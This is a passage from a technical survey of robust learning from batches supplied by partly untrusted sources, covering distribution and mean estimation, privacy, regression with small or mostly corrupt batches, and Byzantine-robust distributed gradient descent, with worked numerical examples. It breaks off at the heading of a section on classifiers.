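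The algorithm solves a semidefinite program instead of searching for an actual group of batches. The solution, called a pseudodistribution, assigns an average value to every low-degree polynomial in the unknowns. These averages may not match those of any real group or mixture of groups. But the program requires the average of every low-degree square to be non-negative, so any inequality with a low-degree sum-of-squares proof must hold for the pseudodistribution.

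Chen and colleagues found a sum-of-squares proof that any group satisfying the limits has an average close to p. The pseudodistribution's average, which the algorithm returns, must therefore also be close to p. They also use sum-of-squares proofs to avoid listing limits for all 2^s sets. The program requires a single proof that covers every set, and for a fixed t it can express this proof with a polynomial number of variables.

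For fixed t, the running time and the number of batches are polynomial, but the powers are large. The number of batches includes a factor of nᵗ/tᵗ⁻¹, which is about 1.6 million for t = 4 and n = 100, before any dependence on s or ε. With t near log(1/ε), the running time and the number of batches are polynomial in s^log(1/ε), which is about 6 × 10¹³ for 1,000 values and ε = 0.01. Jain and Orlitsky's filter needs only variances because it compares each set's variance with an accurate prediction for that set, instead of with one limit for all sets.

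### Distributions with a known shape

Without further assumptions, every method needs many sources when s is large. Even if every source is honest, the sampling error √(s/(nN)) falls to ε/√n only when N reaches s/ε². With 10,000 possible values and ε = 0.05, N must be four million.

If the values have a natural order, the distribution's shape may be partly known. Chen and colleagues give the example of a demand curve, where the values are prices and p gives the probability that each price is the highest a customer would pay. A distribution with a known shape might be monotone, meaning it only falls or only rises along the order, or log-concave, meaning its logarithm is concave, as with a bell curve. Piecewise polynomials, which follow a polynomial of degree at most c on each of r intervals, can approximate both kinds and mixtures of them.

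Two piecewise polynomials can cross only a limited number of times, so the values where one exceeds the other form a small number of intervals. The learner therefore needs accurate probabilities only for unions of a few intervals, not for all 2^s sets. With 1,000 values there are 500,500 single intervals but about 10³⁰¹ sets. Honest batches give accurate estimates for this smaller collection of unions with much less data. After filtering, an existing algorithm fits a piecewise polynomial to the remaining data.

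The filter must now find a union of a few intervals with too much variance, and the limit on the number of intervals is awkward to express in a semidefinite program. In 2019, Chen and colleagues solved this problem with Haar wavelets, which are step functions that compare the two halves of a range, then the halves of each half, and so on. If a sequence of plus and minus signs changes sign only a few times, most of these comparisons give zero. With 1,024 values and four sign changes, at most 41 of the 1,024 wavelet coefficients are nonzero, and a semidefinite program can impose a relaxed form of this sparsity.

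Their first version used sum-of-squares proofs and needed quasi-polynomial time to reach an error near the limit. In 2020, Chen and colleagues combined the wavelets with Jain and Orlitsky's variance comparison. The resulting algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs about r²c² log³(s)/ε² batches, up to further logarithmic factors. The number of batches needed now depends on the number of values only through its logarithm. They note that any method needs at least on the order of rc/ε² batches, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time method can match this.

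Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, removed the dependence on s, so their method also works for continuous quantities. They measure the complexity of a collection of sets by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the collection can divide in every possible way. For unions of k intervals, this is proportional to k, however many values there are. Their polynomial-time algorithm needs about rc√n/ε³ batches, ignoring logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues' method is better when batches are long or ε is very small, and Jain and Orlitsky's is better when there are many pieces or possible values. If p is not exactly a piecewise polynomial, both methods add an error proportional to p's distance from the nearest one.

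This could help a buyer estimate the distribution of document lengths, prices or dates, but not of words, because a vocabulary has no natural order in which probabilities change smoothly.

### From robustness to privacy

In October 2026, Kamath and colleagues used robust batch estimation to protect the privacy of the people who supply the data. An algorithm has pure person-level differential privacy with parameter ρ (ε in their paper) if replacing one person's entire batch changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ρ. Earlier methods took exponential time, gave a weaker form of privacy, or needed many more people.

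Robustness and privacy both limit how much a few batches can affect the result. Kamath and colleagues score each candidate distribution by roughly how many batches the learner would have to discard before the rest supported an estimate near it. Changing one person's batch changes the score by at most one. The algorithm then picks a candidate at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the score rises, so one person can change those probabilities only slightly.

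Jain and Orlitsky's filter doesn't directly provide such a score, and the 2019 sum-of-squares method needs quasi-polynomial time to reach the same accuracy, so Kamath and colleagues designed a degree-6 sum-of-squares program around the variance comparison. It requires the matrix D to lie below a diagonal matrix whose entries have a small sum. For any choice of plus and minus signs, the quadratic expression for a diagonal matrix equals the sum of its entries, because every sign squares to 1. This condition therefore limits the excess variance of all 2^s sets at once.

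To reach a total variation error of τ, the private algorithm needs the following number of people, apart from logarithmic factors:

s/(τ²n) + s/(τ√n ρ) + s/ρ

The first term is the requirement without privacy. With 1,000 words, 100 samples per person, τ = 0.01 and ρ = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the terms are 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000, so privacy adds about 11 percent. The algorithm also tolerates a fraction ε of corrupt batches if τ is at least a constant times ε√(log(1/ε)/n). With 1,000 possible values, the third term alone makes 20 vendors too few, unless ρ is so large that it offers almost no privacy.

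Kamath and colleagues also give evidence that fast algorithms cannot avoid the extra factor of √log(1/ε). They prove that, for batches of at least about log(1/ε) samples, no statistical query algorithm with fixed polynomial resources can achieve a smaller order of error in all cases. Statistical query algorithms use the data only through approximate averages, so a fast algorithm of another kind might still do better.

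### The methods compared

The errors below omit constants and the additional error of order η. The batch counts omit constants and the dependence on the failure probability. For the two methods that assume a shape, they also omit logarithmic factors.

| Method | Error | Batches needed | Running time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Valiant, subset algorithm | ε/√n | (s + n)/ε² | Exponential in s | ε < 1/900 |
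| Qiao and Valiant, tensor algorithm | ε/√n | (sn)^O(n)/ε² | Exponential in n | ε < 1/900, η = 0 |
| Jain and Orlitsky, 2019 filter | ε√(log(1/ε)/n) | s/(ε² log(1/ε)) | Polynomial | ε ≤ 0.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019, fixed t | ε^(1−1/t)√(t/n) | Polynomial, with powers that grow with t | Polynomial, with powers that grow with t² | t ≥ 4 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019, t near log(1/ε) | ε√(log(1/ε)/n) | Quasi-polynomial | Quasi-polynomial | None on shape |
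| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | ε√(log(1/ε)/n) | r²c² log³(s)/ε² | Polynomial | Small ε, ordered values, nearly piecewise polynomial |
| Jain and Orlitsky, 2020 | ε√(log(1/ε)/n) | rc√n/ε³ | Polynomial | ε ≤ 0.4, ordered or continuous values, nearly piecewise polynomial |
| Kamath and colleagues, robust estimator without privacy | ε√(log(1/ε)/n) | s/(ε² log(1/ε)) | Polynomial | Small ε |

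## How well can an average be estimated when honest sources also differ?

Buyers of data often need an average instead of a full distribution. Suppose a buyer pays labelling firms to score a chatbot's answers out of ten and wants the mean score. The simplest method replaces each firm's batch with its mean. The learner then has N numbers, of which a fraction ε may be arbitrary, and can apply any robust estimator designed for ordinary corrupted samples.

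If single scores have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of a batch of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The means of honest batches therefore get closer together as n grows, and the estimator's error shrinks too. The errors below are in units of the standard deviation of a single score.

The median of the batch means is one such estimator. Suppose the scores are Gaussian, n = 100 and ε = 0.05, and every corrupt firm reports a mean that is far too high. With very many firms, 52.6 percent of the honest means fall below the median of all the means. That median is 0.066 standard deviations of a batch mean above the truth, an error of 0.0066.

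No method has a better worst case than the median. As with the two coins, the adversary can make two possible means that are 0.0132 apart look the same, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.0066 for one of them. An adversary who chooses its sources after reading the data can replace the lowest honest means with high ones, which nearly doubles the median's error, to 0.0126.

These errors are all small multiples of ε/√n, which is 0.005 here. Ng and colleagues prove that for Gaussian data the best achievable error is the larger of ε/√n and the ordinary sampling error 1/√(nN), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

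### Heavy tails

Unlike scores out of ten, prices and document lengths can be very far from their mean. If the only assumption is that the variance is at most 1, the corruption error rises from ε/√n to √(ε/n).

As in Jain and Orlitsky's filter, a group of corrupt batches at a distance Δ from the rest adds about εΔ² to the variance. Here the only guarantee is that honest means have a variance of at most 1/n, so the group does not stand out if Δ is below about 1/√(εn). At that distance, it moves the average by εΔ = √(ε/n).

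With ε = 0.05 and n = 100, Δ is 0.45, or about 4.5 standard deviations of a batch mean. If the data were Gaussian, an honest mean would be that far out in only about one in 130,000 batches, and the learner could safely discard the whole group. But if only the variance is bounded, 5 percent of honest means could be that far out.

*High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation with Untrusted Batches* (Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where no learner can avoid this error. With the same ε and n, one sample in 2,000 in world A equals 44.7 and the rest are 0, so the mean is 0.022 and the variance is just under 1. In world B, every sample is 0. Only 4.9 percent of the batches in world A contain a 44.7, so an adversary who controls 5 percent of a large number of sources can replace those batches with zeros. The data are then identical in both worlds, and any estimate is off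 by at least 0.011 in one of them.

Ng and colleagues also cover the cases between bounded variance and Gaussian data. They assume that the average of |x − μ|^v is at most 1, where μ is the mean and v is any fixed number above 1. A larger v means lighter tails, and v = 2 is the bounded-variance case. Up to logarithmic factors, the corruption error is the larger of these two terms (the paper gives their squares):

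(ε/n)^(1−1/v) and ε/√n

The left-hand term is the damage an adversary can do by faking or hiding rare extreme values, and ε/√n is the damage it can do near the centre of the distribution. For v above 2, ε/√n is the larger term when ε exceeds about n^(1−v/2), which is 0.01 for v = 4 and n = 100.

de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, list the corresponding limits for pooled samples, which include √ε for bounded variance and ε for Gaussian data. The table compares pooled samples with batches of 100 at ε = 0.05, leaving out constants and logarithms.

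| Assumption about honest data | Pooled samples | Batches of 100 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1.5 (variance may be infinite) | 0.37 | 0.079 | 5 times |
| v = 2 (bounded variance) | 0.22 | 0.022 | 10 times |
| v = 3 | 0.14 | 0.0063 | 22 times |
| v = 4 | 0.11 | 0.0050 | 21 times |
| Gaussian | 0.05 | 0.0050 | 10 times |

The improvement is largest in the middle of the table because averaging has two effects there. It shrinks the spread by a factor of √n, and it makes the batch means closer to Gaussian, so the adversary has less room to disguise corrupted batches as honest extreme values. For Gaussian data, only the smaller spread helps.

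The median of the batch means is a poor estimator when tails are heavy, because skewed data pull the median away from the mean. Suppose one sample in 200 equals 14.1 and the rest are 0. The variance is just under 1 and the mean is 0.071, but about 61 percent of batches of 100 contain only zeros. The median batch mean is therefore 0, an error of 0.071 even with no corrupt sources.

One remedy is to average several batches together before taking the median. De Juan and Mazuelas study this for single samples, using an estimator that splits the data at random into blocks, averages each block, and returns the median of the block averages. They prove that its error is of order √ε if there are about 2.5 times as many blocks as corrupt samples. Treating each batch mean as a sample gives an error of order √(ε/n).

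For a buyer with 20 suppliers, two of them hostile, the recipe gives five blocks of four suppliers. At least three blocks contain no hostile supplier, so the median lies within the range of the clean blocks' averages. With 10,000 samples per supplier, each clean average has a standard deviation of at most 0.005. The theorem doesn't cover this buyer, because it requires at least 369 sources at 95 percent confidence.

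When the average is a vector with d entries, small errors in each entry can add up, so the learner needs an estimator that controls the error in all directions at once. Aliakbarpour and colleagues note that a standard estimator, applied to the batch means, achieves an error of √(ε/n) if N is at least of order d/ε. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, that is about 20,000 sources, ignoring the constant.

### When honest means differ

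So far every honest source has had the same mean. Labelling firms train their raters differently, though, and one honest firm might score 0.1 points higher than the target on average. For averages, let η stand for the largest distance between an honest source's mean and the target mean. (Aliakbarpour and colleagues write √α for this distance.)

Their mean-shift theorem assumes that honest data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, and that ε and η² are both below 0.1. With enough sources, their algorithm runs in polynomial time and has an error of O(√(ε/n) + η). They also prove that no method can achieve a smaller order of error in the worst case.

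Larger batches reduce √(ε/n) but not η, because, as with discrete distributions, all the honest firms may differ from the target in the same direction.

Differences among honest sources also make hostile ones harder to detect. Suppose honest firms' means range from 0.1 points below the target to 0.1 above it. A hostile firm that reports a mean 0.1 above the target looks like the most generous honest firm, however many scores it delivers. If two firms in 20 do this, they move the overall average by 0.01. If all honest firms had the same mean and n were 10,000, the corruption error for Gaussian data would be only about 0.001.

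The algorithm's analysis shows how the two sources of spread combine. Honest batch means vary by up to 1/n because of sampling and by up to η² because the firms differ. The algorithm looks for a large group of batches whose means have a variance of about 1/n + η² or less in every direction, and returns the group's average. Any two such groups share most of their batches, and the batches they don't share are too few and too close to move either average far. The average it returns is therefore close to that of the honest sources, within a distance of order

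√(ε(1/n + η²))

Checking every possible group would take too long, so the algorithm uses a sum-of-squares relaxation, as Chen and colleagues did for discrete distributions.

With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, this expression is 0.032 for n = 100 and 0.022 for n = 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in data reduces it by less than a third. It never falls below 0.022, however large n is. More data helps little beyond about n = 1/η², where sampling error and differences between honest sources contribute equally. For firms that differ by 0.1 standard deviations, that is only 100 samples each.

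This bound matters most to a buyer who wants the average of its honest suppliers. A buyer who wants some external truth already faces an error of up to η if the honest suppliers are all biased in the same direction, and compromised suppliers hiding among them add at most about √ε η.

Differences among honest sources reduce the number of sources the theorem requires. A learner that can't get closer than η needs less data to get that close, so N must be at least the smaller of d/ε and d/(nη²), apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor. With d = 1,000, n = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the requirement drops from about 200,000 sources to about 100. These figures include the logarithm for a 5 percent chance of failure but not the constant.

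Aliakbarpour and colleagues also allow a fraction α of the samples in honest batches to be bad. Plain batch means no longer work in this setting, because one bad sample can move a mean arbitrarily far.

Honest sources may also fall into distinct groups. *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Managoli, Prabhakaran and Diggavi, 2025) studies k equally common groups with well-separated means, where the goal is to estimate the mean of each honest source's own group. Each source has one Gaussian observation, which can stand for a batch mean. With 50 groups and ε = 0.05, each group contains about 1.9 percent of the sources, so the corrupt sources outnumber it by more than two to one and can overwhelm its data.

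The adversary does best by concentrating on a few groups, so Managoli and colleagues measure the squared error averaged over honest sources, scaled so that a source using only its own data has an error of 1. With very many sources, cooperation reduces the average error to roughly the ratio of corrupt to honest sources, about 0.05 here, and no method can get below a fifth of that ratio. Most honest sources gain a lot from cooperating, but those in the attacked groups gain almost nothing. The average squared error is proportional to ε in this setting, compared with ε² when honest sources share a single Gaussian mean.

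### Mixing large and small suppliers

Real suppliers rarely deliver batches of equal size, and cutting every batch to the size of the smallest would lose most of the benefit of large suppliers.

Ng and colleagues analyse batches of unequal size for Gaussian data with a single shared mean. They sort the sources into groups whose batch sizes differ by less than a factor of two. If a group has N_j sources with about n_j samples each, its error is the larger of 1/√(n_j N_j) and ε/√n_j. Up to logarithmic factors, the best single group gives the lowest error achievable from all the data, so a learner can ignore the other groups.

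Suppose a buyer has 400 large suppliers with 10,000 samples each and a million small contributors with 10 samples each, and ε = 0.05. The large suppliers alone give an error of about 0.0005. The small contributors supply more than twice as much data in total, but their error is about 0.016, roughly 32 times larger. Adding another million small contributors wouldn't help, because their error is already at its limit of about ε/√n_j. Any group reaches this limit once it has about 1/ε² sources, which is 400 here.

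The result assumes that each source is corrupt with probability ε, independently of its size, and a buyer should check this assumption. An adversary free to choose any 5 percent of the sources in this example could take over all 400 large suppliers and still have most of its choices left. Large suppliers are also more attractive targets, since compromising one affects more data. A buyer that relies on its large suppliers therefore needs to estimate the corrupt fraction among those suppliers specifically.

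The best group must also contain enough sources. With three large suppliers and ε = 0.05, two or more are corrupt about 0.7 percent of the time, and the estimate may then be worthless. A buyer with 20 suppliers of very different sizes might find only two or three in each group. Ng and colleagues suggest wider size bands in such cases, which reduce accuracy by a constant factor.

A similar rule applies when a buyer trusts some suppliers more than others. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) gives an algorithm for bounded data whose samples have different, known chances of being corrupt. The algorithm gives less weight to samples with higher corruption rates, and none to samples above a cutoff, where the risk from an extra sample outweighs the information in it.

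### When the corrupt fraction is unknown

A buyer would rarely know ε, but some methods don't need it, including the median and the method that Ng and colleagues use for Gaussian batches of equal size. They use half the sources to estimate the mean roughly and set a window around that estimate. If a batch mean from the other half falls outside the window, they move it to the window's edge, and then they average all of that half's batch means. The window limits how far each corrupt source can move the result, and its width depends on n and N but not on ε. For heavy-tailed data, they do use ε to choose the window.

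Other methods need an upper limit on ε. Their guarantee fails if the limit is too low and is weaker than necessary if it is too high. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) solves this by running the same method with several guesses for ε. Each run gives an estimate and a margin of error, which is valid if the guess is at least the true ε.

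The table shows invented estimates of a mean score for n = 100, with √(guess/n) as the margin.

| Guess for ε | Estimate | Margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.030 | 0.063 | 4.967 to 5.093 |
| 0.2 | 4.980 | 0.045 | 4.935 to 5.025 |
| 0.1 | 5.010 | 0.032 | 4.978 to 5.042 |
| 0.05 | 5.015 | 0.022 | 4.993 to 5.037 |
| 0.025 | 5.080 | 0.016 | 5.064 to 5.096 |

The learner starts with the largest guess and moves to smaller ones as long as all the intervals so far share at least one point. The intervals down to 0.05 all contain the range from 4.993 to 5.025, but the interval for 0.025 doesn't overlap it. The learner therefore stops at 0.05 and returns any point in the shared range.

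If the true ε is 0.04, the true mean also lies in the interval for 0.05, so the answer is off by at most the width of that interval, 0.045. In general, the error is at most twice the margin for the smallest valid guess, and Jain and colleagues prove that no rule for combining the estimates can guarantee a smaller factor. A simpler version that only compares pairs of estimates guarantees an error of at most three times that margin.

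This is useful only if the margins are realistic. For Jain and Orlitsky's filter with n = 100 and ε = 0.05, the proven bound is 1.2 out of a maximum of 2. With margins that wide, nearly any set of estimates would be compatible, and the learner would tend to settle on too small a guess.

A wrong guess of the corrupt fraction may do little harm in practice. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true fraction at 0.20 and varied the guess from 0.01 to 0.46. Most estimators that use a guess performed almost identically throughout, and only one got worse when the guess was too low. The experiments used individual samples, so they apply to batches only when each batch is reduced to its mean.

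Estimation is harder when a buyer knows neither ε nor how much honest suppliers differ. Suppose 18 firms report a mean score of 5.0 and two report 5.2, all from very large batches. The honest average is 5.02 if all 20 firms are honest, but 5.0 if the two are hostile. Jain and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no method can match the best accuracy when both the corrupt fraction and the honest spread are unknown. A good upper bound on either one is enough to match it.

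A buyer with a small amount of trusted data can also try smaller and smaller guesses for both quantities and test each resulting estimate against clean samples, as Aliakbarpour and colleagues propose. Checking a proposed mean to an accuracy of τ takes about √d/τ² clean samples, while estimating the mean from scratch takes about d/τ². With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, that is 10,000 samples instead of a million. The tests they cite were designed for Gaussian data, so a buyer whose data have heavy tails would need a different test.

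## Can regression work with small batches, or when most sources are bad?

Regression can work even when each batch is far too small to fit a model on its own, if enough sources follow the same rule. It can also work when most sources are bad, but then the learner gets a short list of possible answers and needs some trusted data to choose among them.

In linear regression, each sample pairs a list x of d numbers with an outcome y, where y equals w·x plus noise. The learner estimates w, a vector with one coefficient for each number in x. For a buyer of chatbot ratings, x might describe an answer's length, tone and subject, and y might be a labelling firm's score for that answer. If a firm supplies fewer than d samples, infinitely many vectors fit its batch equally well, so the batch alone can't identify w.

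### Comparing batches that are too small to fit

A small batch still gives a rough estimate of w. If the entries of x are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of y times x is w plus an error that is zero on average. This error can be large. For example, if x is Gaussian, d = 10,000, each firm supplies 2,000 samples, w has length 1 and the noise has variance 1, then the error is about three times as long as w.

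If the learner knew which firms shared the same w, it could pool their batches. It could test whether two firms share a vector by measuring the distance between their rough estimates, but only if it knows the noise level accurately. In this example, the squared distance averages 20 if the firms share a vector and 22 if their vectors are at right angles, but it also averages 22 if they share a vector and the noise variance is 20 percent higher.

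Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning for mixed linear regression*, avoid this problem by splitting the batches:

1. Split each firm's batch into two halves and make a rough estimate from each half.
2. Subtract one firm's first-half estimate from the other's, and do the same for the second halves.
3. Take the inner product of the two differences.

The errors in the two halves are independent, so their product is zero on average. On average, then, the result equals the squared distance between the two true vectors, whatever the noise level. In the example, this average is 0 for firms that share a vector and 2 for firms whose vectors are at right angles, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. The standard deviation is proportional to √d/n, so the number of samples the test needs is proportional to √d, whereas fitting a batch alone takes at least d samples. To guard against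 extreme values, Kong and colleagues compute several such products from smaller pieces and take the median.

If all the sources together follow only k different vectors, even smaller batches are enough. The k vectors lie in a k-dimensional space, which the learner can find from batches of two samples. For a batch with samples (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the matrix y₁y₂x₁x₂ᵀ equals wwᵀ on average, again because the two errors are independent. The learner averages these matrices over many batches to find the directions in which the k vectors lie. After projecting onto those directions, it needs only about √k samples per batch for the comparison. With k = 16, 80 samples give the same standard deviation of 0.4 that took 2,000 samples before.

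The full method uses about dk² samples in tiny batches to locate the space, then about k^(3/2) medium batches of √k samples each to form the clusters. Once each cluster has a rough vector, about log k samples are enough to tell which cluster a batch belongs to, so the learner can add many more small batches and refit. These counts omit constants, logarithms and the effect of how far apart the vectors are. The method assumes that every source is honest and has the same distribution of x.

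### Adding an adversary

In *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches*, Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020) add a flexible-set adversary that controls a fraction ε of the batches. To estimate every vector with an error of τ times the noise, their method needs ε to be at most about τ/k. No method could do much better, because the adversary can again concentrate on one group. The step that locates the k-dimensional space has a stricter limit, about 1/k⁴ when the groups are equally common and well separated. For ten groups, that is one source in 10,000, ignoring constants, so the method could not handle even one hostile supplier among 20.

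The robust method also replaces the product of two samples with y²xxᵀ from single samples when it looks for the space. This matrix reveals the same directions only if x is Gaussian. The method uses it because its filter looks for directions in which the data have too much total weight, and a product of two different samples can contribute negative weight, which a single-sample matrix never does. Kong and colleagues leave open how to make the two-sample version robust without on the order of d² samples.

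Higher moments and sum-of-squares proofs do reduce the size of the medium batches, from √k samples to about log k, but they require many more batches, k^O(log k). For k = 100, this would be about 1.6 billion batches if the constant in the exponent were 1.

### Sources that follow unrelated rules

In *Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches*, Jain, Sen and colleagues (2023) drop most of the restrictions on honest data. Each group may have its own distribution of x, the groups' vectors may be close together, and there may be infinitely many groups. Their method recovers the vector of every group that follows a linear rule and makes up at least a share h of the sources. In the remaining sources, y may depend on x in any way.

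The algorithm picks one medium batch and searches for its vector by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a guess in the direction that reduces the squared error. The batch is too small to estimate that direction accurately, so at each step the algorithm uses the tiny batches to find a low-dimensional space that contains it. The algorithm then uses the split-batch comparison to find other medium batches that agree with the chosen one, and averages their estimates of the direction. It also caps the influence of samples with very large errors. Repeating the search from about 1/h randomly chosen medium batches gives a list of about 1/h vectors, including a good one for each large group.

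The new algorithm needs about d/h² batches of two samples, plus medium batches of about √k or 1/√h samples, whichever is smaller. Jain and colleagues tested it in simulations with d = 100 and 16 equally common groups, using 204,800 batches of two samples and 256 medium batches. They varied the size of the medium batches from 4 to 32 samples and averaged the results over ten runs. When medium batches had 4 samples, each group's medium batches held 64 samples in total, fewer than the 100 coefficients to be estimated. The new algorithm had a lower prediction error than the 2020 clustering method at every medium batch size tested, even when the data satisfied the older method's assumptions. When the groups had different distributions of x, the older method failed completely, while the new algorithm still did well.

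These results don't cover a coordinated attack. They assume that each batch consists of independent draws from some distribution, with limits on how widely x can vary, and that batches are independent of one another. A supplier that faithfully delivers data for the wrong task meets these assumptions and at worst adds a wrong vector to the list, but one that reads its competitors' deliveries and writes its own to mislead the algorithm violates them. Jain and colleagues leave corrupted batches to future work.

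### When honest sources are a minority

Suppose only five of a buyer's 20 suppliers are honest. The other 15 could form three groups of five, each producing data from a different vector. The buyer would then see four equally large groups, and the data would be the same whichever group was honest. If the vectors are far apart, any single answer must be wrong in at least three of the four cases.

A learner can still output all four candidates. In list-decodable learning, the learner outputs a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. If h = 1 − ε is now the honest share of sources, then by the same argument the list needs about 1/h entries. Qiao and Valiant suggested this goal for batches in 2017 but left it open.

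Regression on individual samples seems computationally infeasible when most of the data is bad. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier algorithms whose data requirements grow like d^O(1/h⁴), where h is the fraction of the data that is honest. When h is a quarter, 1/h⁴ is 256. The paper also cites a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which suggests that no polynomial-time method exists.

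Their own algorithm for batches runs in polynomial time, even if the adversary chooses its batches after reading the honest ones. The algorithm searches for a vector v and a group of batches whose average gradient at v is zero, so no small change to v would reduce the group's squared error. It also requires the gradients in the group to vary no more than honest ones would.

It follows that v is close to w. Let D be the distance between them, and suppose for simplicity that the entries of x are uncorrelated with variance 1. The average gradient of the honest batches has length D, while the group's average is zero. If honest batches make up a share h of the group, this difference adds at least hD² to the variance of the gradients. But honest gradients have a variance of only about (D² + σ²)/n in any direction, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the group's variance is not allowed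 to be much larger. So hD² is at most a constant times (D² + σ²)/n. When n is well above 1/h, the D²/n term is negligible, and D is at most about σ/√(nh).

Finding such a group is the difficult part. The algorithm may have to follow several possible groups at once, so it returns a list of up to 4/h² vectors instead of about 1/h. With h = 0.25 and n = 100, the list has up to 64 vectors, and the best has an error of about 0.2σ, ignoring constants and logarithms.

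### Shorter lists and smaller batches

Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*, reduce the list to the optimal order, 1/h. They also reduce the batch size, if the distribution of x has well-behaved higher moments. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Average y times x within each batch, and use a list-decodable method for means to get about 1/h candidate vectors. At least one of them is within half of w's length of w.
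2. For each candidate v, replace every y with y − v·x. For the good candidate, what remains is a regression problem whose vector is at most half as long.
3. Repeat on each of the new problems until the best candidate's error is small compared with the noise.

Without pruning, the list would multiply in every round. With four candidates per problem, ten rounds would give about a million. The algorithm therefore keeps a candidate only if there is a group containing about a fraction h of the batches, and the candidate fits nearly all of them better than any distant candidate does. Two distant candidates can't each fit the same batch better than the other, so their groups barely overlap, and only about 1/h candidates that are far from one another can remain.

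The table compares the two algorithms, leaving out constants. The user chooses the number t, and a larger t makes use of higher moments.

| | Das and colleagues | Diakonikolas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per batch | log²(2/h)/h | t²h^(−6/t) |
| List length | 1/h² | 1/h |
| Error of the best entry | σ log(2/h)/√(nh) | tσh^(−3/t)/√n |
| Batches needed | d log(d)/h² honest ones, for an error of about σ | (td)^O(t)/h + 1/h³ in total, up to logarithms |
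| Assumption about x | Limited fourth moments | Limited moments up to order 4t, with sum-of-squares proofs |

For very small h, the required batch size in the right-hand column grows much more slowly. At moderate h, the factor t² cancels this advantage. If all the constants were 1, the newer algorithm would need smaller batches only when fewer than about one in 50 sources were honest.

The number of batches is a more serious obstacle. The batch size depends on a lower power of 1/h than in Das and colleagues' result only when t is at least 7. With t = 7 and d = 100, the proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues uses more than 10¹⁵⁰ batches. Their theorem shows that polynomial-time algorithms can work with much smaller batches, but it doesn't give data buyers a usable method. They also give evidence that algorithms using batches much smaller than log(1/h) would need more than polynomial resources.

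A buyer with large deliveries needs neither algorithm. Suppose each of the 20 suppliers delivers 10,000 samples and w has 100 coefficients. The buyer can run a separate regression on each supplier's data, and the error will be about 0.1σ for the honest suppliers. If at least five suppliers are honest, the buyer can discard any coefficient vector that fewer than five suppliers agree on, which leaves at most four distinct answers.

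### Choosing the right answer with trusted data

The untrusted data alone can't show which entry on the list is right. Das and colleagues suggest setting aside a few samples from a source and choosing the entry that fits them best. This finds the right model for that source, which is useful when different users need different models. But if the samples come from a hostile supplier, this method selects the vector that the supplier planted.

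In the semi-verified model, the learner also has a small set of samples that it knows to be honest. Suppose a list has L entries, one of them within τ of w, where τ is at most σ. Jain and colleagues prove that about (σ/τ)² log(L/δ) honest samples are enough to pick, with failure probability δ, an entry whose error is at most a constant times τ. For 64 entries, τ = 0.2σ and δ = 0.05, that is about 180 samples, ignoring the constant. This number doesn't depend on d, whereas fitting w to the same accuracy from trusted data alone would take about 25 samples per coefficient, or 250,000 when d = 10,000.

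In *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, Liu, Huang and colleagues use trusted data without building a list first. They study distributed training, in which a central server sends the current model to N workers and each returns a gradient computed from its own n samples. Byzantine workers may return anything and collude. The server holds N_A clean samples that the adversary has not seen.

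At each training step, the server combines the gradients as follows:

1. Find the p directions in which the workers' gradients vary most.
2. If the variance is above a set limit in all p directions, score each worker by how far its gradient lies from the average in those directions, relative to the overall spread. Remove workers at random, with probability proportional to their scores, and return to step 1.
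3. Otherwise, use the clean samples to estimate the gradient in the p directions, and the average of the remaining workers in all the others.

A large group of hostile workers can pull the average far from the truth only in the p directions. In every other direction the variance is small, so the average of the honest workers, who make up a fraction h of the total, must be close to the overall average. The clean samples are therefore needed to estimate only p numbers instead of d. The theorem requires p to be above 8/h, which is 40 when a fifth of the workers are honest.

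With p of order 1/h and at least about d/h workers, the error of the combined gradient is at most of order

(σ/√h)(1/√N_A + 1/√n)

where σ now limits the standard deviation of a single sample's gradient in any direction. This holds if the hostile workers are a random selection. If the adversary chooses which workers to corrupt after seeing their gradients, 1/√(hn) replaces 1/√n. Liu and colleagues prove that both rates are optimal up to constants. With h = 0.2, n = 100 and N_A = 50, the formula gives 0.54σ for any d. The clean samples alone would give an error of about 1.4σ for d = 100 and 14σ for d = 10,000.

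Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated linear regression with 500 workers, 100 samples per worker and 50 clean samples. In the harder setting, 400 workers were hostile and sent either random noise or their true gradient with its sign reversed. With 20 coefficients, the method did about as well as two earlier methods that also use clean data. It did better than them with 50 coefficients, and its advantage was larger with 100. It also generally did better when training a small neural network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, though the advantage was slight with only 100 hostile workers.

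The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem of how well the algorithm withstands a determined adversary. Neither attack was designed to defeat this algorithm, whereas the theorem covers adversaries who know it. The regression tests with 400 hostile workers used p = 5, well below the 40 that the theorem requires. The neural network had about 25,000 parameters, which would require more than 100,000 workers under the theorem, ignoring constants.

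## Can a classifier be learned when some sources are adversarial?

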